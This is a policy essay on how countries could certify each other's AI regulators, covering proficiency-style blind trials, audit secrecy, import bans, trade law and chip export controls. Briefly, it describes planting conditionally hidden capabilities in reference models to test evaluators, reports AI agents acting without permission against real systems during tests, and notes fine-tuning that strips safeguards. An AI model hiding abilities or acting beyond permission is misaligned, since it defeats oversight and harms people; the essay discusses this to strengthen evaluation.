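Food safety regulators often rely on laboratories they don't run. An importer can accept a foreign laboratory's measurement of arsenic in rice because an accreditation body has assessed that laboratory, usually against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. The assessors watch the staff at work, check their competence, instruments and records, and ask whether a customer could influence the results. The laboratory has to show that its method works and state how uncertain its measurements are.

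Accreditation covers particular tests, so a laboratory approved to test rice for arsenic isn't automatically approved to test milk for pesticides. An AI testing laboratory could gain accreditation for cyber skills without claiming competence in biology. But assessors would find its method much harder to check, because chemists can test an instrument on a sample with a known amount of arsenic, while no equivalent exists yet for a model's ability to break into a network.

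Many laboratories also take proficiency tests. An organiser divides a batch of rice into identical samples and sends one to each laboratory without revealing the arsenic content. It then scores each result by its distance from the accepted value:

z = (laboratory's result − accepted value) ÷ permitted standard deviation

A laboratory that reports 0.27 milligrams per kilogram, when the accepted value is 0.20 and the permitted standard deviation is 0.02, scores (0.27 − 0.20) ÷ 0.02 = 3.5. Under the usual rule, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a laboratory that scores above 3 or below −3 must find out what went wrong. In some programmes the organiser disguises the sample as an ordinary customer's, because staff may take more care when they know someone is checking.

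In the network's 2024 pilot, three laboratories measured the same thing, as they would in a proficiency test. But nobody knew the right answer beforehand, and the teams met every week to compare their work. The meetings helped them find mistakes, but a proficiency test would have required them to work separately.

### Blind trials with reference models

An AI certifier could create the missing samples by preparing reference models whose abilities it already knows. It could take an open model and train several copies to exploit an invented flaw in invented software, a skill that is difficult but useless to a criminal. It would leave other copies without the skill, so that testers couldn't pass by reporting the skill in every model. Some copies might show the skill only when given a certain tool, or only when given more than 20 million tokens. Each country's testers would receive a batch and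 report which models had the skill.

Open models are now good enough for this. UK AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Suppose a laboratory misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time. If it receives ten models with the ability and the trials are independent, its chance of finding the ability in all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. With 14 models, the chance falls below 5%.

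A laboratory that misses 5% of dangerous abilities takes far more work to catch than one that misses 20%. It would get through a ten-model trial without a mistake 60% of the time, and the certifier would need 59 models to bring that chance below 5%. Requiring a perfect score would also fail some good laboratories, since one that misses only 2% would fail a ten-model trial 18% of the time. But if the certifier allowed one miss, the laboratory that misses 20% would pass 38% of the time instead of 11%.

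These figures assume that a laboratory's mistakes are independent, which is doubtful. They often have a common cause, such as a small budget or a tool that the laboratory never uses. Suppose the skill is hidden in the same way in all ten models, and the laboratory has an 80% chance of knowing how to draw it out. It will then find either all ten or none, so its chance of a perfect score is 80%. If the certifier used five hiding methods, with two models for each, the chance would be 0.8^5, or 33%. A certifier should therefore spend its money on varied models rather than more of the same kind.

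Laboratories in different countries may also share a weakness, because many of them use the same software. Inspect, which UK AISI developed, and Singapore's Moonshot both come with ready-made tests. Shared software makes results easier to compare, but ten countries could make the same mistake and take their matching results as confirmation.

A pass would be weaker evidence than a failure. A skill the certifier has added through extra training may be easier to find than one that emerged while a developer was building a model. Testers might also learn to recognise the certifier's models, which they would rarely mistake for new releases from OpenAI or Google. But a laboratory that can't find a planted skill when told what to look for should not decide whether a frontier model is safe.

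### Secrets that an audit could leak

To repeat a regulator's most important tests, auditors might need the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a version without safeguards. Anyone who stole both could run the model without restriction. Auditors might also need the test questions. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen contains information that would itself help someone make one. In an article that UK AISI summarises, Canada's AI safety institute argues that testers should explain their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous data and details of jailbreaks. Publishing the questions could also spoil the test, since they might end up in the next model's training data.

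Repeating a test can be dangerous. Schwab and colleagues note that UK AISI and two developers disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents had acted without permission against real systems and people during tests. UK AISI recorded 19 such events in ten runs. An auditor repeating such tests would need an isolated computing facility, which few international organisations have.

Trager and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. They worried that the IAIO's staff could learn a company's algorithms or training methods, and that hackers could steal data from its computers. Their main answer is to leave the inspection of companies to the home regulator, which would act as a firewall. This protects the secrets while the IAIO is checking laws and budgets, but it works less well when the IAIO has to judge the tests, because the firewall also keeps much of the evidence from it.

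Trager and colleagues suggest copying how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handles sensitive information that must be shared. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed hidden nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency began to consider intelligence from governments, while keeping its own ability to check it. Staff signed non-disclosure agreements, only a few people could see the material, and the agency punished leaks and improved its security. A government could also brief the director general privately. Trager and colleagues cite research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, who argue that these precautions led governments to share more.

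The comparison has an important weakness. Governments that gave intelligence to the IAEA were usually exposing another country's secrets, and they gained if the agency acted on the information. In an AI audit, a government would have to reveal its own companies' secrets to an organisation whose staff might include a rival's citizens, in return for a certificate it might have expected anyway. Trager and colleagues themselves expect governments to withhold some information that it would be in the public interest to share, and they conclude that the IAEA's methods would reduce the problem but not solve it.

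They suggest that the IAIO could sometimes accept a standard that a government recommends without hearing the technical reason for it, though other countries would then find the standard less persuasive. The IAIO could also ask for information that is less sensitive. For example, if a new model matches an older one's test scores with a tenth of the computing power, a regulator can see that training has become ten times as efficient without learning how. A government that still refused to share could run its own assessments of other countries, as the US aviation authority does.

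Blind trials avoid much of the difficulty because the certifier owns the reference models. A laboratory needs to reveal only its verdicts and can keep its methods and its work for companies confidential.

### What a certifier could check now

Some of the work needs no new science. Auditors could visit a regulator, choose five recent tests and ask for the records listed in the network's guidance. They could check whether the testers had a version of the model without safeguards, how many tokens and attempts the testers allowed, and whether anyone read the transcripts. If a file contained secrets, the auditors could read it on the regulator's computers and take away only their conclusions. They would look for problems such as a test that stopped when the money ran out but was recorded as a pass.

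Auditors could also have a second laboratory repeat one of the regulator's tests on an open model, since that requires no company's permission. The second team should first follow the regulator's written method exactly, to check whether it is complete, and then try its own. In the 2024 pilot, following the same method would have uncovered the software faults in the mathematics test, and trying a different one would have shown how much the prompts affected the reading scores.

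Blind trials would take longer to set up. Cyber skills are the best place to start, because a computer can check whether the model took control of the target machine. Help with biological weapons is much harder to test this way. A realistic trial may need human volunteers and laboratory work, and a harmless imitation of the skill might have little in common with the real one.

No certifier can yet confirm that a frontier model lacks a dangerous ability. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on even the longest of its narrow cyber tasks, at 12 hours, so these tasks could not establish the upper limit of either model's ability. A good laboratory can report that its tests are too easy to measure a model's limits, and an auditor should give it credit for doing so.

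A certificate should be equally specific. It might record that a country's testers found the planted cyber skill in all 14 reference models, using up to 30 million tokens per attempt, and that nobody has checked their work on biology. A foreign government could then rely on the cyber results and ask for more evidence before it accepted the regulator's decisions about biological risks.

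## Can AI products from uncertified countries be kept out?

Governments can enforce a ban on a foreign airline because its aircraft have registration numbers and need permission to land. But an AI model can enter a country as a download, or people there can use it while it stays on a foreign server. An import rule would have to specify what it covers, and some options are much easier to police than others.

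| What the rule would cover | What an official could observe | What the official would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A model sold as software | The contract, the payment and the seller's name, but no shipment | Where and how the developer trained it |
| Access over the internet | The company's website and app, its payments, and traffic to its servers | Which model is answering, if a local company resells the service under its own name |
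| A product with a model inside, such as a robot | The shipment, its declared contents and where a factory assembled it | Which model it contains, and whether an update will replace it |
| A product designed with AI | The finished product | Whether the designers used AI, and whose |

Customs officers can help mainly with physical products that contain a model. Earlier in 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission announced a bar on imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots, according to *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026). Officers can check where a robot came from, but if the rule depended on where the robot's model was trained, they would have to rely on what the importer told them. A technical agency could compare the model's weights with those of known models, but only if the manufacturer provided the weights.

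### An insulin pump with borrowed code

Suppose Germany and Canada are both certified, and a German company exports an insulin pump to Canada. The pump contains no AI model, but one of the company's engineers used a coding model from an uncertified country to write the software that calculates each dose.

A customs officer in Montreal would see a German pump with a German invoice. Canada's health regulator would see much more, including test results and a list of third-party software components. The coding model would not be on that list, because no part of it is in the pump. The regulator could require the company to declare every model its engineers used. The company could answer from its software bills, but it might not know about models an engineer used through a private account.

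Tracing code gets harder further back in the supply chain. The pump's software might include 200 open-source packages maintained by volunteers around the world. If each package had a 2% chance of containing code from an uncertified model, and the chances were independent, the probability that all 200 were free of such code would be 0.98^200, or less than 2%. Under a strict rule, almost every such pump would then be illegal without anyone knowing it.

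Complete records might still leave the model's origin in doubt. When several countries contribute to a product, customs law usually assigns it to the last one to change it substantially. A developer could train a model in an uncertified country and have a subsidiary in a certified one adjust it. If officials judged the adjustment by how much computing it took, they would miss some of the most important changes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards in minutes.

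Developers can also train a model partly on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. The United States says that Chinese start-ups have used it to extract capabilities from American models on a large scale, a claim Beijing dismisses. Customs law has no obvious way to determine which country a distilled model comes from.

Tracing the code would do little to protect patients, because a dosing error is equally dangerous whoever wrote the code, and the health regulator can look for the error by testing the pump. The import rule that Trager and colleagues propose would be far easier to enforce if it covered models that companies sell, host or build into products, but not design tools.

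### Weights that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them without a seller, a payment or a shipment. A copy from a server in a certified country is identical to one from the developer. Gomes reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Free programs can run the smaller ones on an ordinary computer, where no cloud provider can monitor them.

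The trade penalty is also weaker for a company that gives its model away, because it loses no sales of the model when a country bans it, although it may lose customers for its paid services. No one can recall the existing copies if the developer's country loses its certificate.

Gomes argues that restrictions without a lawful alternative push people towards tools that nobody supervises. The evidence includes a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. That figure is a weak measure of use because it includes suspicions, and the survey does not show how many more people would have used the tools if employers had allowed them. But it still gives a certifier good reason to expect a lot of evasion.

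The best reply is that a government doesn't have to control every copy. It can forbid hospitals and banks to use models from uncertified countries, cloud companies to host them, and public bodies to buy them. These organisations keep records and have a lot to lose by breaking the rules. Gomes, who is sceptical of restrictions on access, agrees that liability law can apply to companies that deploy modified models and platforms that host them.

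### What recent bans have achieved

In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models are mostly free to download. Federal civilian agencies must stop buying its products and remove any they have. The order dates from July, exempts national security systems and lets agencies request exceptions, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

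The order covers 102 agencies, but there is no public evidence that any of them was using DeepSeek (ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026)). It may therefore have its effect mostly by influencing others. Experts in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) think it could deter American companies too, though it is too early to tell.

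The order also applies to other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which raises the same problem as the insulin pump. American contracting rules partly solve this by requiring federal contractors to search the information they already hold for banned products and report what they find, without requiring an audit. This is practical, and it puts the duty on a company that could lose its contract, but a contractor that never recorded which models its engineers used would have nothing to report.

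*DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) lists the reasons for the order as data going to servers in China, possible malware and the general risk to federal systems. The order was not a judgement on China's AI regulator. According to the National Law Review, such orders follow an assessment of the supplier, for which a federal council consults the intelligence agencies. An excellent audit result for the Chinese regulator would probably not have changed the outcome.

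A ban that starts with government offices can grow. In 2017 American agencies had to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. *Removal of Kaspersky-branded Products*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that the company now can't sell any antivirus or cybersecurity products in the United States. Antivirus software depends on constant updates from its maker, so cutting off the company soon makes old copies much less useful, whereas AI model weights keep working once they have been downloaded.

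Restrictions on online services can also change a company's behaviour. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy and reopened it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and ways to object. The authority had leverage because OpenAI controlled the servers and wanted Italian customers. In February 2025 South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek, but only on their own computers.

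Public bodies can apply similar controls to what they download. In July 2026 CISA told US federal agencies to judge whether an open-source project is trustworthy before approving it, and to keep a record of what they use. The guidance also covers open-weight models, according to Paubox's *CISA releases open source security guidance for federal agencies*.

### Would the bans break trade law?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) generally forbids its members to favour one member's goods over another's, or their own goods over imports. A certified country that admitted Japanese AI products and refused Brazilian ones would need an exception. Government purchasing is largely outside these rules, so the DeepSeek order is easier to defend than a general ban. China's commerce ministry still called the order discriminatory, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*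 (Zhang, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times.

In an appendix to the IAIO proposal, Trager and colleagues argue that trade law would allow the bans. Members may restrict trade when this is necessary to protect life, health or public morals, provided that they do not discriminate unjustifiably or use safety as a cover for protectionism. To decide whether a ban is necessary, WTO judges consider:

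- how important its aim is;
- how much it contributes to that aim;
- how much it restricts trade;
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

Trager and colleagues think the dangers of AI are serious enough to satisfy the first test, and that if the bans reduced the risk, they would probably pass the others. They acknowledge that trade law might not cover AI at all, and that the exceptions only arguably cover rules about how a product was made. Their argument is reasonable, but earlier cases suggest that the design of the bans would matter a great deal.

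The closest precedent is a United States ban on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against the way it was applied. The United States had required other countries to adopt essentially the same rules as its own, and had refused shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boats used turtle-safe nets. It then agreed to accept different programmes that worked about as well, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban. By the same reasoning, governments could probably require a certificate for AI, but would have a weak case for refusing a demonstrably safe model solely because its home country was uncertified.

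In 2005 the United States lost a case that Antigua had brought over online gambling. The judges agreed that a country could ban online gambling to protect public morals, an argument that might also support a ban on AI for social scoring. They ruled against the United States because its law appeared to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races. The United States would have a similar problem if it excluded models from uncertified countries while its own regulator had no certificate.

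The appendix also relies on the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which covers product rules and favours those based on international standards. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could write the standards. But in 2012 the Appellate Body refused to treat a standard for dolphin-safe tuna as international, because the organisation that set it was not open to every WTO member. If a few like-minded governments founded the IAIO and admitted others only by invitation, its standards could be refused international status for the same reason.

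The security exception lets a government take action that it "considers necessary" for its essential security, but only in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel decided that it could check whether such an emergency existed. In 2022, other panels rejected the American security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs. The exception might cover a ban on a military rival's models, but it would be hard to use against a friendly country because its AI regulator was short of staff.

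These rulings are now hard to enforce. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses before a panel can appeal anyway and leave the case undecided, as the United States did over steel. The EU, China, Japan and some other members have agreed on a substitute appeal process for disputes among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

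A large country could therefore ban uncertified AI with little to fear from the WTO. Retaliation would be a greater concern, since China's commerce ministry responded to the DeepSeek order by promising "all necessary measures" against any substantive harm. A small country that lost its certificate unfairly would have no dependable court to turn to, so the IAIO would need its own appeals process.

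### How the EU judges foreign privacy regulators

Since 2000, the European Commission has decided which countries protect personal data well enough to receive it from the EU without extra safeguards. These adequacy decisions are close to a single market certifying other countries' regulation, although they control data leaving the EU rather than products entering it.

The Commission examines a country's privacy law, its international commitments, the limits on state surveillance, and whether people can enforce their rights in court. It also checks that the country has an independent data protection authority that has adequate powers and works in practice. Protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though the laws can differ. The Commission consults European privacy regulators, needs the approval of member governments, and reviews each decision at least every four years.

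At the end of 2025, 25 years after it began, the list had only 15 countries and territories, including Japan, South Korea, Uruguay and the Isle of Man. An AI certifier working at the same pace would leave most of the world uncertified.

The United States has been the hardest case. Its first arrangement, Safe Harbour, let American companies receive data if they promised to follow a set of privacy principles. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, and the EU's Court of Justice struck the arrangement down in 2015. The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016, but the court struck it down in 2020 because American surveillance went further than necessary and Europeans had no effective way to challenge it. A third arrangement followed in 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September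 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed.

The Commission had strong commercial reasons to approve the United States, and judges twice found that it had been too lenient. The IAIO would face similar pressure to approve its most powerful members, and its design includes no equivalent court.

Companies kept sending data across the Atlantic after both rulings, largely by switching to standard contracts in which the recipient promises to protect the data. But in 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €1.2 billion for transferring data under such contracts without enough protection from American surveillance.

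A similar route for AI would let a developer in an uncertified country submit its model to a certified country's testers and accept legal liability there. It would also answer the objection from the shrimp case. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) go further, proposing that governments license private regulators and that each company choose one accepted by the countries where it wants to sell. They doubt that governments can agree on common rules, and cite an effort to harmonise medical device regulation that began in 1992 and failed after twenty years.

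The drawback is that a government has less reason to improve its regulator if its best companies can enter foreign markets without a national certificate. Pressure on a whole country can work, at least for a time. To join the WTO in 2001, China had to change how it managed state-owned companies and strengthen intellectual property protection, though Hadfield and Clark note that people still dispute how durable the changes were.

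## Can chip exports depend on a country's regulation?

Banning imports of an AI model does little if anyone can download it, but a government can refuse to export the chips that would train the next one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms: large data centres are visible, sellers can withhold chips, and regulators can count computing operations.

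The supply chain also depends on very few companies. Nvidia and a few other American companies design most advanced AI chips, TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. American export law applies to this chain through the foreign-direct product rule, which covers goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Brazil can therefore need an American licence.

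Export controls weaken once the buyer has the chip. Ansari points out that on their own they provide no way to verify who is using it or for what.

### What the United States has asked of buyers

The main American measures since 2025 have set conditions on access to chips, but none has made access depend on how well a country regulates AI.

| Measure | Security of the buyer | Alignment with the United States | Investment or payment |
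|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gulf agreements, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sales to China, January 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Draft worldwide rule, March 2026 | Yes, for large orders | Possibly, for the largest | Yes, for the largest |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |

The diffusion rule came closest to a worldwide system of grades. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, issued it in the last week of the Biden administration. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) divided the world into three groups:

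- Eighteen partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy without a limit on quantity.
- Most other countries had a quota of about 50,000 advanced chips each for 2025 to 2027. Small orders, up to about 1,700 chips per buyer per year, didn't count.
- For countries under an American arms embargo, including China, officials would normally refuse a licence.

The quota was in units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Each country had 790 million units, enough for 50,000 chips at 15,800 units each, about the rating of an Nvidia H100. The quota would have covered only 12,500 chips with four times that rating.

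A country could host many more chips if an approved company built the data centre. One kind of approval allowed a company up to 320,000 chips in a single country by 2027, and these did not count towards the country's quota. Another let companies from the 18 partners build almost anywhere, but they could put no more than 7% of their computing power in any one country outside the group.

Approved companies had to account for their chips twice a year, cut ties with Chinese military and intelligence bodies, and remove advanced Chinese chips from their supply chains. Their server rooms could not have windows, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify their cybersecurity every year. They had to make sure nobody used the chips for censorship or arbitrary surveillance, and they could not train the most advanced closed models outside the 18 partners. Washington imposed these conditions, including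 the limits on use and frontier training, directly on companies. The host country's AI regulator had no part in them.

A government could double its chip quota by signing an agreement with the United States. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that such agreements would have covered export controls, clean energy and technology security, and that the exemption from quotas was for countries that protect technology well and share American security interests. Washington was therefore judging how other countries regulated exports, not AI. The AI Act, for example, binds all 27 European Union member states, but only ten of them were among the 18 exempt partners, so Germany could buy chips freely while Poland had a quota.

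The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The rule was withdrawn too early to show whether quotas would have led any government to change its laws.

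### Deals, drafts and the rule of November 2026

The administration negotiated with individual governments instead. During President Trump's visit to the Gulf that month, the United Arab Emirates promised to align its security rules with American ones to keep chips from leaking to others. It also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 of the Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The published terms did not require either country to have a regulator that could stop a dangerous model.

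In January 2026 BIS eased its policy on sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, which were no longer the most advanced. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) reports that an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before export. President Trump had also demanded a 25% share for the US government, which he secured through a tariff, according to MeriTalk. The eased policy covered only direct exports from the United States to China and Macau. Officials would still normally refuse exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere because of its ownership, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

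Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) describes a much broader draft rule, which surfaced in March and would have required companies to get American permission for almost every export of AI chips, to any country. Larger orders would have faced stricter conditions. 3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change* reports that orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have gone through a simplified process, while buyers of 200,000 or more would have had to invest in American data centres and might have had to accept inspections. The diffusion rule had not required such investment, as Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* notes. Freifeld's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the draft on 13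 March without giving a reason.

Bills in Congress have focused on China and security. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips rented over the internet. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review chip sales to China much as it reviews arms sales, and the Chip Security Act would require ways to verify a chip's location.

BIS itself issued a rule on remote access in November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country, or to companies owned by a company based there. The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass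 them on.

Singapore's presence on that list is the best evidence that a country's AI regulation doesn't affect whether it is listed. Singapore has some of the most experienced government testers of AI models, but the US government still listed it because the decision depended on whether chips sold to Singapore stay there.

### How a condition on regulation could work

If an exporter took regulation into account, it would still need to judge separately whether each buyer could keep the chips secure, because a certifier would judge only the country's regulator. A country could have an excellent regulator but lax customs checks, and chips sent there might be diverted.

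The IAIO could certify AI regulators if it existed. Until it does, the United States could assess foreign AI regulators itself, as its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does with foreign aviation regulators. That would be quicker, but other countries would have less reason to trust the results, because the FAA applies standards that ICAO's members agreed on and there are no equivalent standards for AI regulators.

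The grades might look like this. They are hypothetical, with quantities taken from the diffusion rule and counted in chips equivalent to an H100.

| What the audit finds | New chips over three years | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can test a frontier model and stop its release | No quota | Regular audits |
| It can oversee data centres but relies on a partner to test models | 100,000 | No frontier training |
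| It has serious gaps and an agreed plan to fix them | 50,000 | Only companies based in a top-grade country run the data centres |
| It has no certificate | 1,700 per buyer per year | None |

Quotas of this size would not prevent large training runs. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 50,000 of them in one place would complete 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, in about 58 days. Even 1,700 could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 in under six months. A country in the second row could train a frontier model with its quota, so the ban on training one would matter more than the number of chips. Enforcing that ban would require someone to check what the data centres were running.

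Exporting governments also need to plan for a country losing its certificate. Under the diffusion rule, licences for advanced chips would generally have lasted one year. If governments kept that period, they could stop issuing new licences as soon as a country lost its certificate and let the existing ones run out. Buyers would know in advance how long they had, which matters because data centres take years to build and pay for.

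The chips already in the country would keep working. Nvidia could stop providing repairs and software updates, and foreign companies could close the data centres they run there, but a local owner could carry on. The country would, however, be unable to keep up with frontier development. Ansari cites an estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models doubles about every six months. At that rate, a country with just enough chips to train a frontier model today would, in two years, have a sixteenth of what it needed.

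Better algorithms, however, reduce the number of chips a country needs. If the computing needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years, as Ho and colleagues' estimates suggest, then in two years a country could reproduce today's frontier model with a tenth of the chips needed now. Cutting off its supply would therefore be a weak response if its regulator had been letting developers release models with today's dangerous abilities.

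Some engineers want chips that stop working without a current licence. In one design, security circuits spread across the chip would track a usage allowance that falls with each authorised computation. If the importing country lost its certificate, the exporter would not renew the allowance. Ansari says this kind of metering still needs research, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and that such chips would take another four years to become widespread. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they are meant for debugging, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them.

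Governments would also be reluctant to accept a switch like this. A government might accept losing future deliveries if its regulator failed an audit, but not losing the chips that run its hospitals' software. A certifier could instead apply the allowance only to very large clusters, which few services outside AI companies need.

### Heim's club for overseeing computing power

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a narrower condition, under which advanced chips would go only to countries that oversee the companies providing computing power. This "club approach" comes from the IAIO proposal. Trager helped write both papers.

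Cloud companies in a member country would have to keep data centres secure, record who uses large amounts of computing, check what customers tell the regulator, and cut off customers who break the rules. An auditor could test much of this with ordinary records, since a company that rents out 10,000 chips for two months has a customer's name, a contract and a bill. Software can also often tell AI training from other work by its use of electricity and network capacity. In a test cited by Ansari, the software was right 95% of the time, but nobody has shown that it would do as well against a customer who was trying to hide the training.

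The club's standards are easier to audit than the IAIO's, but they cover less. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a cloud company can't confirm that a customer tested its model properly without access to the customer's code and data. A country could meet the club's standards for computing power even if its regulator approved models that failed safety tests.

Heim and colleagues compare the club to the FATF, arguing that easy access to American banks depends on meeting FATF standards. The comparison is a little too strong, because the FATF doesn't ask banks to cut off countries on its grey list. Heim and colleagues also see an important difference in motives. Most governments want to stop organised crime and terrorist financing, but a government that doubts AI is dangerous might advertise weak oversight to attract data centres, as Ireland attracted companies with low taxes.

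They also warn that the club might harm the American chip industry, and that it would work only while the United States and its allies kept their lead in hardware.

### Smuggling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that no company could stop smuggling on its own. He said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China.

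In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Huang said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia was still investigating. Even if his account is accurate, Nvidia is poorly placed to judge which customers might divert chips, because it profits from every sale.

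Even one smuggling network can move thousands of chips. Gomes describes one that shipped at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false papers to hide their destination. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. If they all reached one data centre, they could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about eight weeks.

Certification could make smuggling easier in one respect, because a top grade would remove a country's quota and smugglers could then buy chips there for customers elsewhere. An auditor should therefore compare the country's import records with the chips in its data centres. If Malaysia had imported 60,000 chips and inspectors could find only 52,000 in its data centres, its government would have to explain the other 8,000 to keep its grade.

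Technology can help with the count. The diffusion rule suggested checking a chip's location by how quickly it replies to a nearby server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and have to go both ways, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can't be more than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds. The check proves little if the owner turns the chip off, but inspectors could start with the chips that don't respond. Nvidia has its own system for detecting smuggling, Fleet Intelligence.

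### Renting chips in another country

A company that can't import chips can rent them in another country. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips used for AI. A developer in an uncertified country could send its data to one of those 30, train its model there and download the finished weights without any chip crossing a border.

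BIS (2026) gives this as the reason for its November rule, which treats remote access more like a physical shipment. But the rule depends on who the customer is and where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese developer could hide behind a new company registered in Dubai. The data centre would have to identify the real owner, a task the FATF also sets for banks and many of its members do poorly.

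For a certifier, the equivalent rule would have to apply to the developer as well as the data centre. Suppose Brazil is certified and a firm from an uncertified neighbour wants to rent 20,000 chips in São Paulo. Under the IAIO's proposed licensing scheme, the data centre could accept the firm only if the firm held a developer's licence, which Brazil could issue after its own examination of the firm and its model. Brazil's regulator would then be responsible for work that no other competent regulator was overseeing. This would be excessive for small rentals, and data centres could serve a foreign hospital or university without requiring a licence.

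A developer could also split its training among several data centres, so that each operator sees only a modest customer. Heim and colleagues compare this to breaking a large bank deposit into small ones. They think it is hard at the frontier, because a developer might need ten or more providers, each with thousands of suitable chips, and training across them is slow. Regulators in different countries would still have to share customer records to detect the splitting, which could conflict with privacy law.

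### Chinese chips and Chinese controls

A country that lost access to American chips might turn to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. But Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and the smuggling suggests that China is short of advanced chips itself. Gomes cites 2025 data from the research group Epoch AI, in which the United States had about three quarters of the computing performance of the world's AI clusters and China had about 15%. Epoch AI counts clusters by location, regardless of who made the chips, so the data don't show how much Huawei could export.

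A small country would need far fewer chips than either power, especially to run models rather than train them. Gomes also cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A buyer can partly make up for slower chips by using more of them. An uncertified country could probably buy enough Chinese chips to run existing models long before it could buy enough to train a new frontier model.

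Washington has also tried to discourage the use of Chinese chips. When BIS withdrew the diffusion rule in 2025, it warned companies about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips and named Huawei's Ascend line. A country that bought from Huawei because it had failed an audit might therefore find it harder to return to American suppliers after fixing its regulator.

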